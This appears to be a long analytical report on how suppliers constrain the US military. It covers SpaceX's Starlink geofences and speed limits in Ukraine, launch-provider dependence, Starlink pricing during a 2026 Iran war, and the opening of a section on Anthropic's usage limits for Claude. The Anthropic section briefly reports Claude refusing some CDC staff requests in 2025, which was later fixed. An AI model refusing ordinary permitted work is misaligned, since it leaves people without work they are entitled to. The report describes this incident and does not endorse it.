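In September 2022, Ukraine planned a surprise attack with sea drones on Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. A year later, Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk said that Musk had ordered his engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the coast to stop the attack. Musk replied that the area had no coverage at the time and that he had refused an emergency request to provide it.

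Isaacson conceded that he had misunderstood. The Daily Wire reported that The Washington Post, which had published an excerpt, corrected it to say that Musk had disabled coverage within 100 kilometers of the Crimean coast before the attack began. The Ukrainians discovered this and asked him to activate coverage there, and he refused. According to KTVZ, Isaacson said the policy predated the attack but the Ukrainians did not know about it.

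The correction makes Musk's conduct easier to defend, because declining to extend a free service is less serious than withdrawing it during an operation. But SpaceX kept the boundary secret, which let the Ukrainians prepare an attack that depended on a connection they did not have. If they had known about the limit, they could have planned around it.

Musk said that if he had agreed, SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation," Fortune (2023) reported. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky, replied that civilians were dying because of the lack of Starlink service, according to Snopes (2023).

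### The Kherson shutdown

In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious incident from the same weeks. Ukraine was retaking territory around the southern city of Kherson when Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson and part of Donetsk province, according to three people familiar with the order. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. One of the three people dated the order to September 30, 2022, and the other two to around then.

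During the outage, Ukrainian soldiers lost contact with one another, surveillance drones stopped transmitting, and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later recaptured both Beryslav and Kherson. One witness said the outage lasted several hours, and another said it lasted several days.

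SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. CNN had reported sudden outages along the whole front on September 30, 2022, which supports the date. The soldiers' accounts alone would also fit troops advancing past an existing geofence. Reuters' three sources contradict that explanation, since they said coverage had reached Ukraine's prewar border with Russia until Musk gave the order. The case for a deliberate shutdown therefore rests mainly on the accounts of three anonymous people, though they agree on the main facts.

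They believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation. Russian President Vladimir Putin had threatened on September 21 to use nuclear weapons if Russia's territory was at risk, and US security officials told Musk privately that they took the threat seriously. Musk asked them where and how Ukraine was using Starlink on the battlefield, so he was making a military judgment without knowing much about the operations it would affect.

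### A demand for money

On September 8, 2022, SpaceX's director of government sales also asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Ukraine's service and supply more terminals, which would cost $124 million over the rest of the year. A senior defense official put the cost for a full year at almost $380 million. In CNN's October report on the request, the same official complained that SpaceX had "the gall to look like heroes" while others paid so much.

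*Elon Musk retreats from demand for help with funding Starlink in Ukraine* (Barton, 2022) reports that Musk promised to keep funding the service a day after threatening to stop. The Pentagon had confirmed that it was talking to SpaceX but said it was also looking at other options. According to Babel, Musk then said that SpaceX had withdrawn its request, and complained that only 10,630 of the 25,300 terminals in Ukraine had paying customers.

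Musk gave up his demand for funding but kept the limits on how Ukraine could use Starlink, even though in theory a supplier should find it easier to win more money than to control how its customer fights. This may be because the funding demand was in the news and made SpaceX look greedy, while few people outside the company knew where it had drawn its geofences.

### "Never meant to be weaponized"

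SpaceX first defended its limits publicly in February 2023. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told a conference in Washington that Starlink was "never meant to be weaponized" and that Ukraine had used it in ways that were "not part of any agreement." *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* (Roulette, 2023) reports that she described a contract with the Ukrainian government for humanitarian purposes, such as connecting hospitals, banks and families. She accepted that soldiers used Starlink to communicate but objected to "offensive purposes," including the control of drones. She said SpaceX had taken steps to limit that use but did not explain what they were.

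Starlink's published terms were broader and vaguer than her account. *SpaceX never intended Starlink internet to be 'weaponized' in Ukraine* (Duffy, 2023) quotes them as describing the service as "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry." Taken literally, that covers an air-defense gun as well as a bomber drone. But a statement about what a product is designed for reads more like a disclaimer of liability than a ban. Ukraine could reasonably have believed that its military use was acceptable, particularly since SpaceX knew about it and kept sending terminals.

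When reporters asked whether SpaceX had foreseen offensive use before it shipped terminals to a war zone, Shotwell said, "We didn't think about it." She also said she understood why Ukrainians had used Starlink that way, since they were fighting for their country, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. SpaceX was setting the limit on offensive use after its customer had come to depend on the service, much as in a hold-up problem.

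Musk himself called Starlink the backbone of Ukraine's communications at the front, but wrote that "we will not enable escalation of conflict that may lead to WW3," according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). The risk of escalation is a stronger argument than the one about civilian purposes, because a private company that helps sink a nuclear power's fleet shares some responsibility for what happens next. Russia had also already warned at the United Nations that such commercial satellites "may become a legitimate target."

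Critics answered that SpaceX had no objection to military use when the customer was American. Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023) pointed to Starlink's role in recent US Army experiments in firing on targets faster. If SpaceX replied that the Army had its own arrangement with the company and answered to an American president, it would be giving up the claim that the technology was never meant for weapons. The dispute would then be about who may authorize that use.

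After the Crimea story broke, two Democratic senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Elizabeth Warren, questioned why Musk rather than a US official was deciding when Ukraine could use the network, Fortune (2023) reported. Shaheen said she had already asked the administration about this in classified briefings and had not received answers.

### The Pentagon contract of June 2023

On June 1, 2023, the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. It withheld the terms "for operational security reasons," according to The Daily Star's *SpaceX's Starlink wins Pentagon contract for satellite services to Ukraine*. Until then, SpaceX had supplied Ukraine through donations, foreign buyers and a smaller agreement with a US aid agency.

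Militarnyi's *SpaceX relinquishes control of ‘Ukrainian’ Starlink terminals to Pentagon* reports Isaacson's claim that Musk sold the US military "total control" of some Starlink equipment and service, including the geofencing and the terms of use. Musk had asked Isaacson late one night, "Why am I in this war?" If Isaacson is right, Musk solved this problem by letting the US government decide where and how that equipment could be used. But Isaacson was relying on conversations with Musk, as he had for the Crimea story he had to correct, and neither party has published the contract.

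The price is also uncertain. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Confirms Nearly $23 Million Annual Contract for Ukraine Starlink Service* gives a figure far below the roughly $400 million a year Musk had said the service cost. The research firm Quilty Space described an ongoing agreement worth $537 million. The Pentagon would need more than 23 years to spend that much at $23 million a year, so the two figures probably cover different services or contracts.

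Any control the Pentagon bought seems to have covered only a small share of the terminals. In December 2024, a new contract extended Starshield, SpaceX's more secure service for governments and militaries, from 500 terminals in Ukraine to 3,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024). By April 2025, Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals in all. Poland had bought about half of them and was paying for their subscriptions.

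Ukraine also began to use Starlink more aggressively. By 2025, some of its sea drones and bomber drones carried Starlink antennas, which let operators steer the drones and identify targets by video. Reuters could not establish whether SpaceX objected. The company may have relaxed its limits, or the Pentagon may have allowed uses that SpaceX had not.

### Looking for a substitute

Ukrainian officials had reason to worry about Starlink in March 2025, when the Trump administration suspended their access to American satellite imagery. Musk wrote that month that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. He then promised that SpaceX would never turn it off or use it "as a bargaining chip," according to CircleID. Reuters' account of the Kherson order, published four months later, made that promise harder to trust.

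Ukraine had no good alternative to Starlink. In July 2025, SpaceX had more than 7,900 satellites in orbit. Its nearest rival, OneWeb, which is part of the French company Eutelsat, had about 650. Ukraine had also shown interest in GOVSATCOM, a European Union project to pool satellite capacity for governments. A senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that replacing Starlink would take time and money, while with Starlink "we have a working system."

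Ukraine's position had barely improved by October 2026. *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ukraine still had no real alternative to Starlink. Russia claimed that Ukraine was guiding long-range strikes with a different terminal weighing 6 kilograms. *This is not Starlink* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian presidential adviser would neither confirm nor deny the claim.

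### Cutting off Russian users

Russian troops had also obtained Starlink terminals, and in January 2026 they stepped up attacks on Ukrainian supply lines after Russian developers began fitting the terminals to drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). A geofence could not solve this problem because both armies were using the service in the same places.

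In early February, SpaceX and Ukraine's defense ministry introduced a list of approved terminals and a maximum speed. Owners had to register their terminals' identification numbers, and SpaceX disconnected unregistered terminals. A Ukrainian deputy battalion commander quoted in *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’* (Post, 2026) said that Russian drone pilots had to pass on information by radio, which he could intercept. In *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, Kolomychenko (2026) judged that Russia could eventually replace the service.

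The measures helped Ukraine but also made it more dependent on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. According to Mukhina (2026), in *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government*, by October ordinary Starlink terminals on drones had stopped working above about 160 kilometers an hour, so faster drones needed Starshield.

### The speed limits of late 2026

Ukraine spent the summer of 2026 asking for permission to use Starlink over Russia, partly to hit missile launchers. Zelensky raised the request with President Trump on July 28 and gave Musk one of Ukraine's highest honors. The Financial Times reported that Musk was open to the idea if the White House approved. *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia* (Taradiuk and Zadorozhnyy, 2026) cites three sources who said Musk was still against it.

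In mid-October, Ukrainian drones that relied on Starshield suddenly lost their connection at high speed. *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (Blann and Morton, 2026) says that the restrictions lasted more than a week and that commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions. On October 24, Ukraine's defense ministry recorded stable connections above 400 kilometers an hour.

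Nobody accepted responsibility for restricting Ukraine's access. Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and therefore set any limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that nobody in the government had asked for a change. Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon," but he also said that Musk had "put it back." CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cites people familiar with the matter who said that the decision was Musk's.

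Musk then gave another explanation, saying that Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks and that SpaceX had closed a "loophole." Serhii Beskrestnov, a defense adviser to Zelensky, replied that the speed limit on civilian Starlink, as low as 70 kilometers an hour in places, already made it too slow for such strikes. Musk's explanation also fits poorly with the loss of Starshield connections, which he had said were a matter for Washington.

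In November, Ukraine reported a new Starshield speed limit of 161 kilometers an hour over Russian-occupied territory. Zelensky said the limit made it impossible to use interceptors there against Russia's Shahed attack drones. SpaceX told Axios there had been "no change," according to Heins's *Ukraine seeks explanation on Starshield speed restrictions from US* (2026). The company later attributed the problems to technical causes, according to Militarnyi's *SpaceX Cited Technical Reasons for Starshield Restrictions on Ukraine* (2026).

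### Why the limits held

SpaceX needed technical control to enforce its limits, because an army fighting for its country's survival was unlikely to give up a useful weapon just to comply with the terms of service. But SpaceX had the same control in 2025, when Ukraine was flying bomber drones with Starlink antennas, so this control does not explain which limits the company chose to enforce.

The lack of a military contract mattered in 2022. Associated Press' *Elon Musk’s refusal to provide Starlink support for Ukraine attack in Crimea* noted that SpaceX had made no commitment to the Pentagon in Ukraine when Musk refused the Crimea request. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall concluded that the military needed assurances that commercial services would be available in wartime. Yet if CBS's sources are right, Musk restricted Starshield in 2026 despite a contract. Either the contract allowed this,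 or he ignored its terms and the government let him.

The limits probably lasted mainly because Washington tolerated them. In 2022, American officials shared Musk's fear of escalation, and there is no public record of an attempt to make him restore service at Kherson. In 2026, Ukraine needed approval from both the White House and Musk to use Starlink over Russia, so his opposition did not block any known American order. SpaceX was imposing its limits on a foreign army that had no substitute for Starlink, and the American government, which could have punished the company, had little reason to do so.

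That tolerance has weakened in Congress. Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat due to lead the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, warned in November that lawmakers could restrict funding for SpaceX systems unless they got answers about Ukraine. On December 6, two Republican representatives questioned the military's reliance on the company, and one raised the possibility of the Pentagon developing its own satellite network, according to Mollman's *Elon Musk’s influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* (2026). Ukraine has less time. Its Starshield agreement with the US government expires in mid-2027, according to Militarnyi's *Starshield Contract Expires in 2027* (2026), and Kyiv is seeking an extension.

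## Launch providers, Starshield and the Pentagon

SpaceX's limits in Ukraine applied to a foreign army, but the US military also depends on the company for satellite launches and communications. Part of that dependence came from an effort to stop relying on an earlier sole supplier, United Launch Alliance (ULA).

### United Launch Alliance

In December 2006, Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their government rocket businesses into a joint venture, ULA. Commercial demand was too weak to support two competing companies, and the Pentagon wanted to keep both rockets, the Atlas V and the Delta IV, so that a fault in one would not stop every launch. The merger preserved that protection but left the government with one seller. Until 2015, no other company held the certification needed to launch the most important military and intelligence satellites. *National Security Space Launch* (McCall, 2020)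 links policymakers' later interest in competition to this period with a single provider.

The Air Force paid ULA for each rocket and, under a separate contract, for keeping its engineers, launch pads and other fixed assets ready. These capability payments came to $800 million or more a year. The Air Force made them because military satellites often run late and it wanted a launch team on hand whenever a satellite was ready. But the payments made each rocket look cheaper than it was, and a new competitor would have had to cover its own fixed costs.

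In March 2014, Elon Musk told a Senate subcommittee that the government was paying an average of $380 million per ULA launch and that SpaceX could provide a launch for about $90 million. ULA put its own average at about $225 million. Much of the gap between the two ULA figures came from different ways of counting the capability payments.

ULA also depended on a supplier of its own. The Atlas V's main stage used the RD-180, an engine built by the Russian company NPO Energomash. In May 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's annexation of Crimea, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin said Russia would no longer sell the engines for American military launches. This was a use condition, and one that a foreign government had announced. Russia did not enforce it, and the engines kept arriving.

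Congress restricted military use of the RD-180 in December 2014, then loosened the restriction because the Air Force could not give up the Atlas V before a replacement was ready. ULA used the time to stockpile engines. When Russia halted deliveries in March 2022, ULA already had all the engines it needed. The last Atlas V to carry a national security satellite flew in July 2024, ten years after Rogozin's announcement.

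### How SpaceX became the second source

Rising costs led the Air Force to adopt a new buying strategy in November 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022). Under that strategy, the Air Force agreed in December 2013 to buy 36 rocket cores, or main stages, from ULA. SpaceX sued in the Court of Federal Claims in April 2014, arguing that the Air Force should have let it compete for some of those launches. It dropped the case in January 2015, when the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition.

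The Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in May 2015. In April 2016, SpaceX won the first launch open to competition, an $82.7 million GPS satellite launch on which ULA did not bid.

The Pentagon therefore had only one certified supplier for more than eight years. For much of that time, SpaceX had no suitable rocket, since the Falcon 9 first flew in June 2010. Certification came five years later, after a formal process that took about two years and cost the Air Force more than $60 million.

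That was cheap because others had paid for most of the development. NASA had contributed $396 million toward the Falcon 9 and the Dragon spacecraft so that they could carry cargo to the International Space Station, and SpaceX could also expect commercial customers. The military funded the next generation of rockets much more directly. In 2018 it promised up to about $2.3 billion in development awards to ULA, Blue Origin and Northrop Grumman, partly to end its reliance on the Russian engine. It then chose ULA and SpaceX for the launches, so Blue Origin and Northrop Grumman received none of that work.

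ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, first flew in January 2024. A year later it still lacked certification, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) listed SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy as the only active certified vehicles. This made SpaceX, which had begun as the alternative to a sole supplier, the sole supplier for the time being.

### Three companies under contract, one able to fly

The Space Force, which took over the launch program from the Air Force, tried to spread the work more widely. On April 4, 2025, it awarded three companies contracts for about 54 of its most demanding missions (U.S. Space Force, *Space Systems Command awards National Security Space Launch Phase 3 Lane 2*, 2025). It expected to order the missions through fiscal 2029.

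| Company | Missions expected | Anticipated value | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | Falcon rockets certified and available |
| ULA | 19 | $5.4 billion | Vulcan grounded after losing its payload on November 15 |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.4 billion | New Glenn uncertified, and grounded since an explosion in May |

The expected value averages about $212 million per mission for SpaceX, $282 million for ULA and $341 million for Blue Origin. If SpaceX could have flown ULA's 19 missions at its own average price, the government would have saved about $1.3 billion. That is a crude estimate of what the government pays for a second source, because some satellites are heavier or need higher orbits and cost more to launch on any rocket. The gap is wider in the first orders, which Space Systems Command (2025) announced the same day. The seven SpaceX missions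 average $121 million each, and the two ULA missions average $214 million.

By late 2026 the government was paying for a competitor to SpaceX that it could not use. The solid rocket boosters on ULA's Vulcan had malfunctioned on its second flight, in 2024, and its fourth, in February 2026. The rocket still delivered its payload to the intended destination both times, but after the February malfunction the Space Force stopped using it for national security missions while ULA investigated. In October the Space Force moved six launches to SpaceX, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026).

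ULA hoped to prove the rocket sound on November 15 by launching 40 satellites for Amazon's internet service. Something went wrong ten minutes into the flight, and the satellites never reached orbit. *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (Smith, 2026) calls it the first total failure in ULA's history. The company could not simply go back to its older rocket, the Atlas V, because Boeing had already contracted for the six that remained.

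Blue Origin, the third company, could not yet help. Its New Glenn rocket exploded on the launchpad in May, and the company aimed to fly again in January 2027. It would then have to complete the required certification flights. *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026) quotes Todd Harrison, a space analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, who asked how long ULA would need to regain certification and called the situation "a real mess." The Space Force said it expected its providers to be able to launch national security missions "in the coming months."

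A contract with a second supplier lowers the replacement time only if that supplier can deliver. Novelly cites the research firm Quilty Space, which found that established companies typically launched a new rocket for the first time two to four years later than planned, and that new providers averaged fewer than three launches a year in their first five years. Before the Vulcan failure, Quilty projected a shortfall of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030.

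The Space Force has tried to keep ULA in business despite these problems. Smith reports that the service intends to give ULA some of SpaceX's later missions in exchange for those it moved, so that each company ends up with the same number. The exchange protects the second source for the 2030s but does not reduce reliance on SpaceX in the meantime.

SpaceX also plans to use the Falcon 9 less and concentrate on Starship, a much larger rocket. Novelly notes that Starship seems to have been designed more for Starlink satellites than for military ones. A supplier's commercial plans can leave the government without something it relies on, as AT&T's did in 1982 when the company gave up the corporate structure that the Defense Department wanted to preserve. No one has suggested that SpaceX is changing rockets to put pressure on the Pentagon.

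### The threats of June 2025

During a public quarrel in 2025, President Trump and Musk tested how far the government could do without SpaceX. Musk had left his post in the administration and was attacking the president's tax and spending bill. On June 5, Trump wrote on social media that canceling Musk's government contracts and subsidies would be the easiest way to save money. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft.

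Dragon was then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Its rival, Boeing's Starliner, had returned empty in 2024 after thruster trouble, and its two crew members later came home on a Dragon. Carrying out Musk's threat would therefore have hurt NASA badly. *Trump Threat to Pull Musk Contracts Imperils US Space Ambitions* (Grush, McBride and Pashankar, 2025) describes it as a response to Trump's threat to pull his contracts. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, after a stranger on his social network advised him to cool off.

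The threat was not very credible, because SpaceX would have lost its revenue from those missions and probably much of its other government work if it had carried it out. Doing so would also have given the administration a strong reason to use its legal powers against the company.

Trump's threat lasted longer. On June 9, an official at the General Services Administration asked the Defense Department, NASA and others for "scorecards" on their SpaceX contracts. According to Investing.com's *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, the scorecards listed each contract's value and whether a competitor could do the work, so they in effect measured the government's outside options.

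The purpose of the reviews of SpaceX's contracts is disputed. The Journal described a search for waste. In a Reuters report carried by GDN Online, four people said the White House had ordered the Pentagon and NASA to gather details of the contracts, worth about $22 billion in total, to prepare for possible retaliation. Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam* adds that Pentagon officials were considering a smaller role for SpaceX in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system.

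The officials concluded that most of the contracts were essential to the Defense Department and NASA. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can't Quit Elon Musk's SpaceX* reports that only a few might face further scrutiny. These accounts all rely on the Journal's anonymous sources, but they are consistent with later events. The government kept giving SpaceX work, and by May 2026 Musk was accompanying Trump on a state visit to China.

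The review does not show that SpaceX could have ignored the government. The president could have kept the essential contracts and still denied the company new ones, or obstructed its launch licensing and access to radio frequencies. Canceling the essential contracts would have punished SpaceX but also hurt the government. SpaceX also depended less on government revenue than a typical defense contractor, since only about a fifth of its revenue came from the US government.

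### The price of connecting a drone

The 2026 war with Iran gave SpaceX a chance to use its position to raise a price. The United States opened its bombing campaign on February 28 with strikes that included LUCAS drones, which fly to a target and explode on impact. The manufacturer, SpektreWorks, had copied the design from Iran's Shahed-136. Some of the drones carried small satellite terminals so that operators could steer and track them.

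On March 1, an X user posted a picture of a LUCAS drone that seemed to have a built-in Starlink terminal. Musk replied that using commercial Starlink in weapons violated the terms of service for every user and that SpaceX shut down such use "when discovered." He added that the US government operated a separate network, Starshield, which was "not under SpaceX control." DroneXL's *LUCAS Drone's Starlink Terminal Alarms Russian Military Analysts* (2026) noted that the two kinds of terminal can look identical from the outside, so the photograph could not show which service the drone was using.

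In the days after Musk's post, SpaceX executives told Pentagon officials that the military was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000, according to a Reuters investigation published on May 26 (Jeans, 2026, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*). The executives argued that the drones were using Starlink as aircraft do, so the Pentagon should pay for the aviation tier instead of the cheaper one for vehicles and users on land.

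The Pentagon replied that SpaceX had designed the $25,000 monthly fee for aircraft, which fly repeatedly. A LUCAS drone uses the connection for minutes or hours and then destroys itself. A drone that flew for six hours would use less than 1 percent of the month covered by the fee. SpaceX could answer that a drone moving fast over a war zone needs a reliable connection during those hours, however few.

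Both arguments are reasonable, and neither determines a single fair price. There was no competing seller to establish one, so the outcome depended on how badly each side needed an agreement. The Pentagon was increasing its strikes and agreed to pay.

Jeans writes that the new fee almost doubled the cost of each drone, for which the Pentagon had been paying about $30,000. That compares the full $25,000 fee with the price of the drone alone. If the $30,000 excluded the connection, the total cost per drone rose 57 percent, from $35,000 to $55,000. TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon's Ever-Growing Dependence* (2026) puts the price of the drone alone at about $35,000, which would make the new total about $60,000.

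The Pentagon could afford to pay because the alternatives were much more expensive. A current Tomahawk cruise missile costs $2 million or more, though it is far more capable. But SpaceX could not have raised the fee without limit. According to TWZ, a swarm of drones could share a few terminals, passing information among themselves by radio. If one drone in ten carried a terminal, even the higher fee would add only $2,500 to the average cost per drone. The military could also send drones without terminals against fixed targets, although operators could not then redirect them.

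Some Pentagon leaders remained unhappy with the deal. During a ceasefire in April, officials met Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired Air Force general who runs SpaceX's defense business, to discuss the price again. The Pentagon was also considering more than 3,500 additional Starshield subscriptions, only 100 of them at the aviation tier. That order would cost about $234 million a year at the reported prices, or more than $1 billion if SpaceX charged the aviation rate for all of them. Reuters could not establish what prices the two sides were discussing or whether they had reached a deal.

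Elon Musk and the Pentagon both rejected the Reuters report. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that its claims were "simply not based in reality," though his department had earlier declined to comment on the price increase. Musk called the article false and then said that someone had improperly used the civilian Starlink system for military purposes. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Says America's Kamikaze Drones Used the Wrong Starlink Subscription* reports that he blamed the drones' manufacturer in a further post. The Pentagon denied breaking its agreement with SpaceX.

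Neither denial identified a wrong figure, and Reuters had seen Pentagon documents and interviewed five people. Musk acknowledged a dispute over which service the drones should use but said nothing about what the Pentagon had paid, so Futurism went too far in arguing that he had confirmed the article while attacking it. His explanation is also compatible with a price increase, since moving the drones from the wrong service to the right one could have been why SpaceX charged more.

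### Phone service for Iranians

SpaceX and the Pentagon were also arguing about a way to get ordinary Iranians online. In January 2026, while Iran's government was blocking the internet and suppressing protests, SpaceX waived its subscription fee for people in Iran with Starlink terminals, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Free Starlink in Iran as Internet Blackout Persists* (2026). The Trump administration smuggled in more than 6,000 terminals. Once the war began, the authorities in Iran confiscated terminals and jammed their signals in the major cities.

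Within a week of the first strikes, Pentagon officials asked SpaceX about a service that would connect ordinary mobile phones directly to its satellites. Jeans reports that SpaceX proposed charging as much as $500 million to launch it and $100 million a month to run it, which alarmed defense officials. The Next Web's *SpaceX wants the Pentagon to pay five times more for Starlink* repeats those figures from Reuters. The first year would have cost up to $1.7 billion, about 15 percent of Starlink's 2025 revenue.

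SpaceX had more reason to charge for the phone service than in January, when it gave up modest fees from a limited number of users whose terminals were already in Iran. A phone service for the whole country would take up much more of its network, and SpaceX might have had to adapt its satellites or protect them from jamming. Still, no other company could offer the Pentagon a comparable service within weeks, so officials had little means of judging whether the price reflected the cost. Reuters could not determine whether the two sides had agreed on a price.

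### Why SpaceX asked for money

SpaceX's terms did set a condition on use by banning commercial Starlink from weapons. In Ukraine, the company enforced limits on where and how soldiers could use the network. The Pentagon could avoid the ban by connecting the same drone to Starshield instead and paying more. The condition therefore worked much like the one in IBM's lease with the government, which allowed the use of other cards for 15 percent more rent. It helped SpaceX charge different customers different prices.

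Musk had said publicly, on the second day of a war, that SpaceX would shut down any weapon it found on the commercial service. That statement may also have strengthened the company's position in the talks, because officials relying on the drones could hardly have ignored it. Jeans does not report that executives repeated it to the Pentagon, and TWZ notes that nobody outside the talks knows what SpaceX would have done if the military had refused to pay.

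Musk had little apparent reason to want a real ban on American military use. In 2022 he had feared that Ukrainian attacks would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons, but Iran had none. SpaceX had been seeking military business for years. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public in June 2026, and higher revenue would make it more attractive to investors. SpaceX seems to have used its leverage to get money because it valued that more than any say over the targets.

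A launch company would also find it hard to enforce a limit on use, because it has no control over a satellite once it separates from the rocket. The company could refuse to launch a satellite whose purpose it disliked, but it may not know the purpose. Three of the nine missions that the Space Force assigned in April 2025 were classified. With Starlink, SpaceX can disconnect a terminal at any time, so the absence of limits there is more significant.

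The government could also respond to a ban much more forcefully than to a high price. The Defense Production Act, which gives military orders priority, fits SpaceX better than it fits an AI developer. SpaceX already sells launches and satellite connections to the Pentagon, so it could not easily claim that an order for them required a new product. Officials who think a price is too high can pay it and argue later, as the Pentagon did in April. They would not have that option if they learned during a war that a supplier had forbidden an operation, and would have much more reason to use compulsion.

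SpaceX's contracts may also rule out such limits. *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* (Copp, 2023) reports that before Musk's refusal over Crimea, officials had paid little attention to whether a contract should require the supplier to agree to combat use. Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's head of acquisition, said he simply expected that anything the Air Force bought could support combat. The terms of the 2023 Starshield agreement are not public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon obtained a written promise of wartime service.

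Even a firm promise would not have fixed the price or created a competitor. The Pentagon office that buys satellite service said in May 2026 that it was working with other companies on alternatives. On the day the Reuters story appeared, the Space Force announced a $2.29 billion agreement with SpaceX for the backbone of a new military data network. In July, the Space Force awarded SpaceX $1.6 billion for 18 more Falcon 9 launches, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Secures $1.6 Billion To Launch Space-Based Sensing Sats* (2026). In September, SatNews' *Space Force Grants SpaceX Architectural Design Authority* (2026) reported that SpaceX would have authority over the data network's design.

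## Anthropic and the Department of War, 2025 to 2026

The Pentagon paid when SpaceX asked for more money, but it set out to replace Anthropic when the company asked it to accept two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic sued over how the government went about this, and the two lawsuits put much of the bargaining on the public record, including emails between the negotiators.

### How the military came to rely on Claude

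American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. In June 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Pentagon approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work, and in August Anthropic agreed to supply all three branches of government.

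Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated these facts as undisputed in her August 2026 ruling. She found that the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk in Anthropic before March 2, 2026. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some staff requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

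Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model." It relied on Claude directly on its own networks and indirectly through its contractors' software. Ending a contract would stop only the direct use, and the Pentagon would have to make many other companies rebuild their products to stop the indirect use.

### Limits that existed only on paper

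Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave as intended, running software that monitors for harmful use and can intervene, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software recorded a risk score for each request but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was also looser than its public one. By January 2026 the military policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

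These bans were purely contractual, because Anthropic handed a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, which then ran it. The company could not read the military's requests, alter the model or shut it down. A model in use does not change by itself, and Anthropic could not patch it like ordinary software. To update it, the company had to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before approving. The government's case later centered on the company's influence over these replacements.

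### Three months of emails

The Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" during talks about putting Claude on its AI platform GenAI.mil. The term would also have covered the department's contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions to its bans later caused trouble. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. In a memo the following March, he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain." Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy.

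Both accounts could describe the same offer. An exception makes a ban more flexible, so Anthropic could reasonably have seen it as a concession. But an officer with minutes to decide would have to call the company for permission, and might prefer a fixed rule he could at least plan around.

In his emails Amodei defended the bans mainly as judgments about what Claude could do safely, arguing, for example, that using it for surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In public he made a broader political argument. He called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments in a January essay, and discussed the subject with *The New York Times* on February 12. Hegseth said publicly that the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars." Amodei and Michael complained to each other about the "noise," but Lin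 described their private talks as respectful throughout.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on February 24. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He did not say that the model was unsafe or open to tampering.

He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead compel it under the Defense Production Act.

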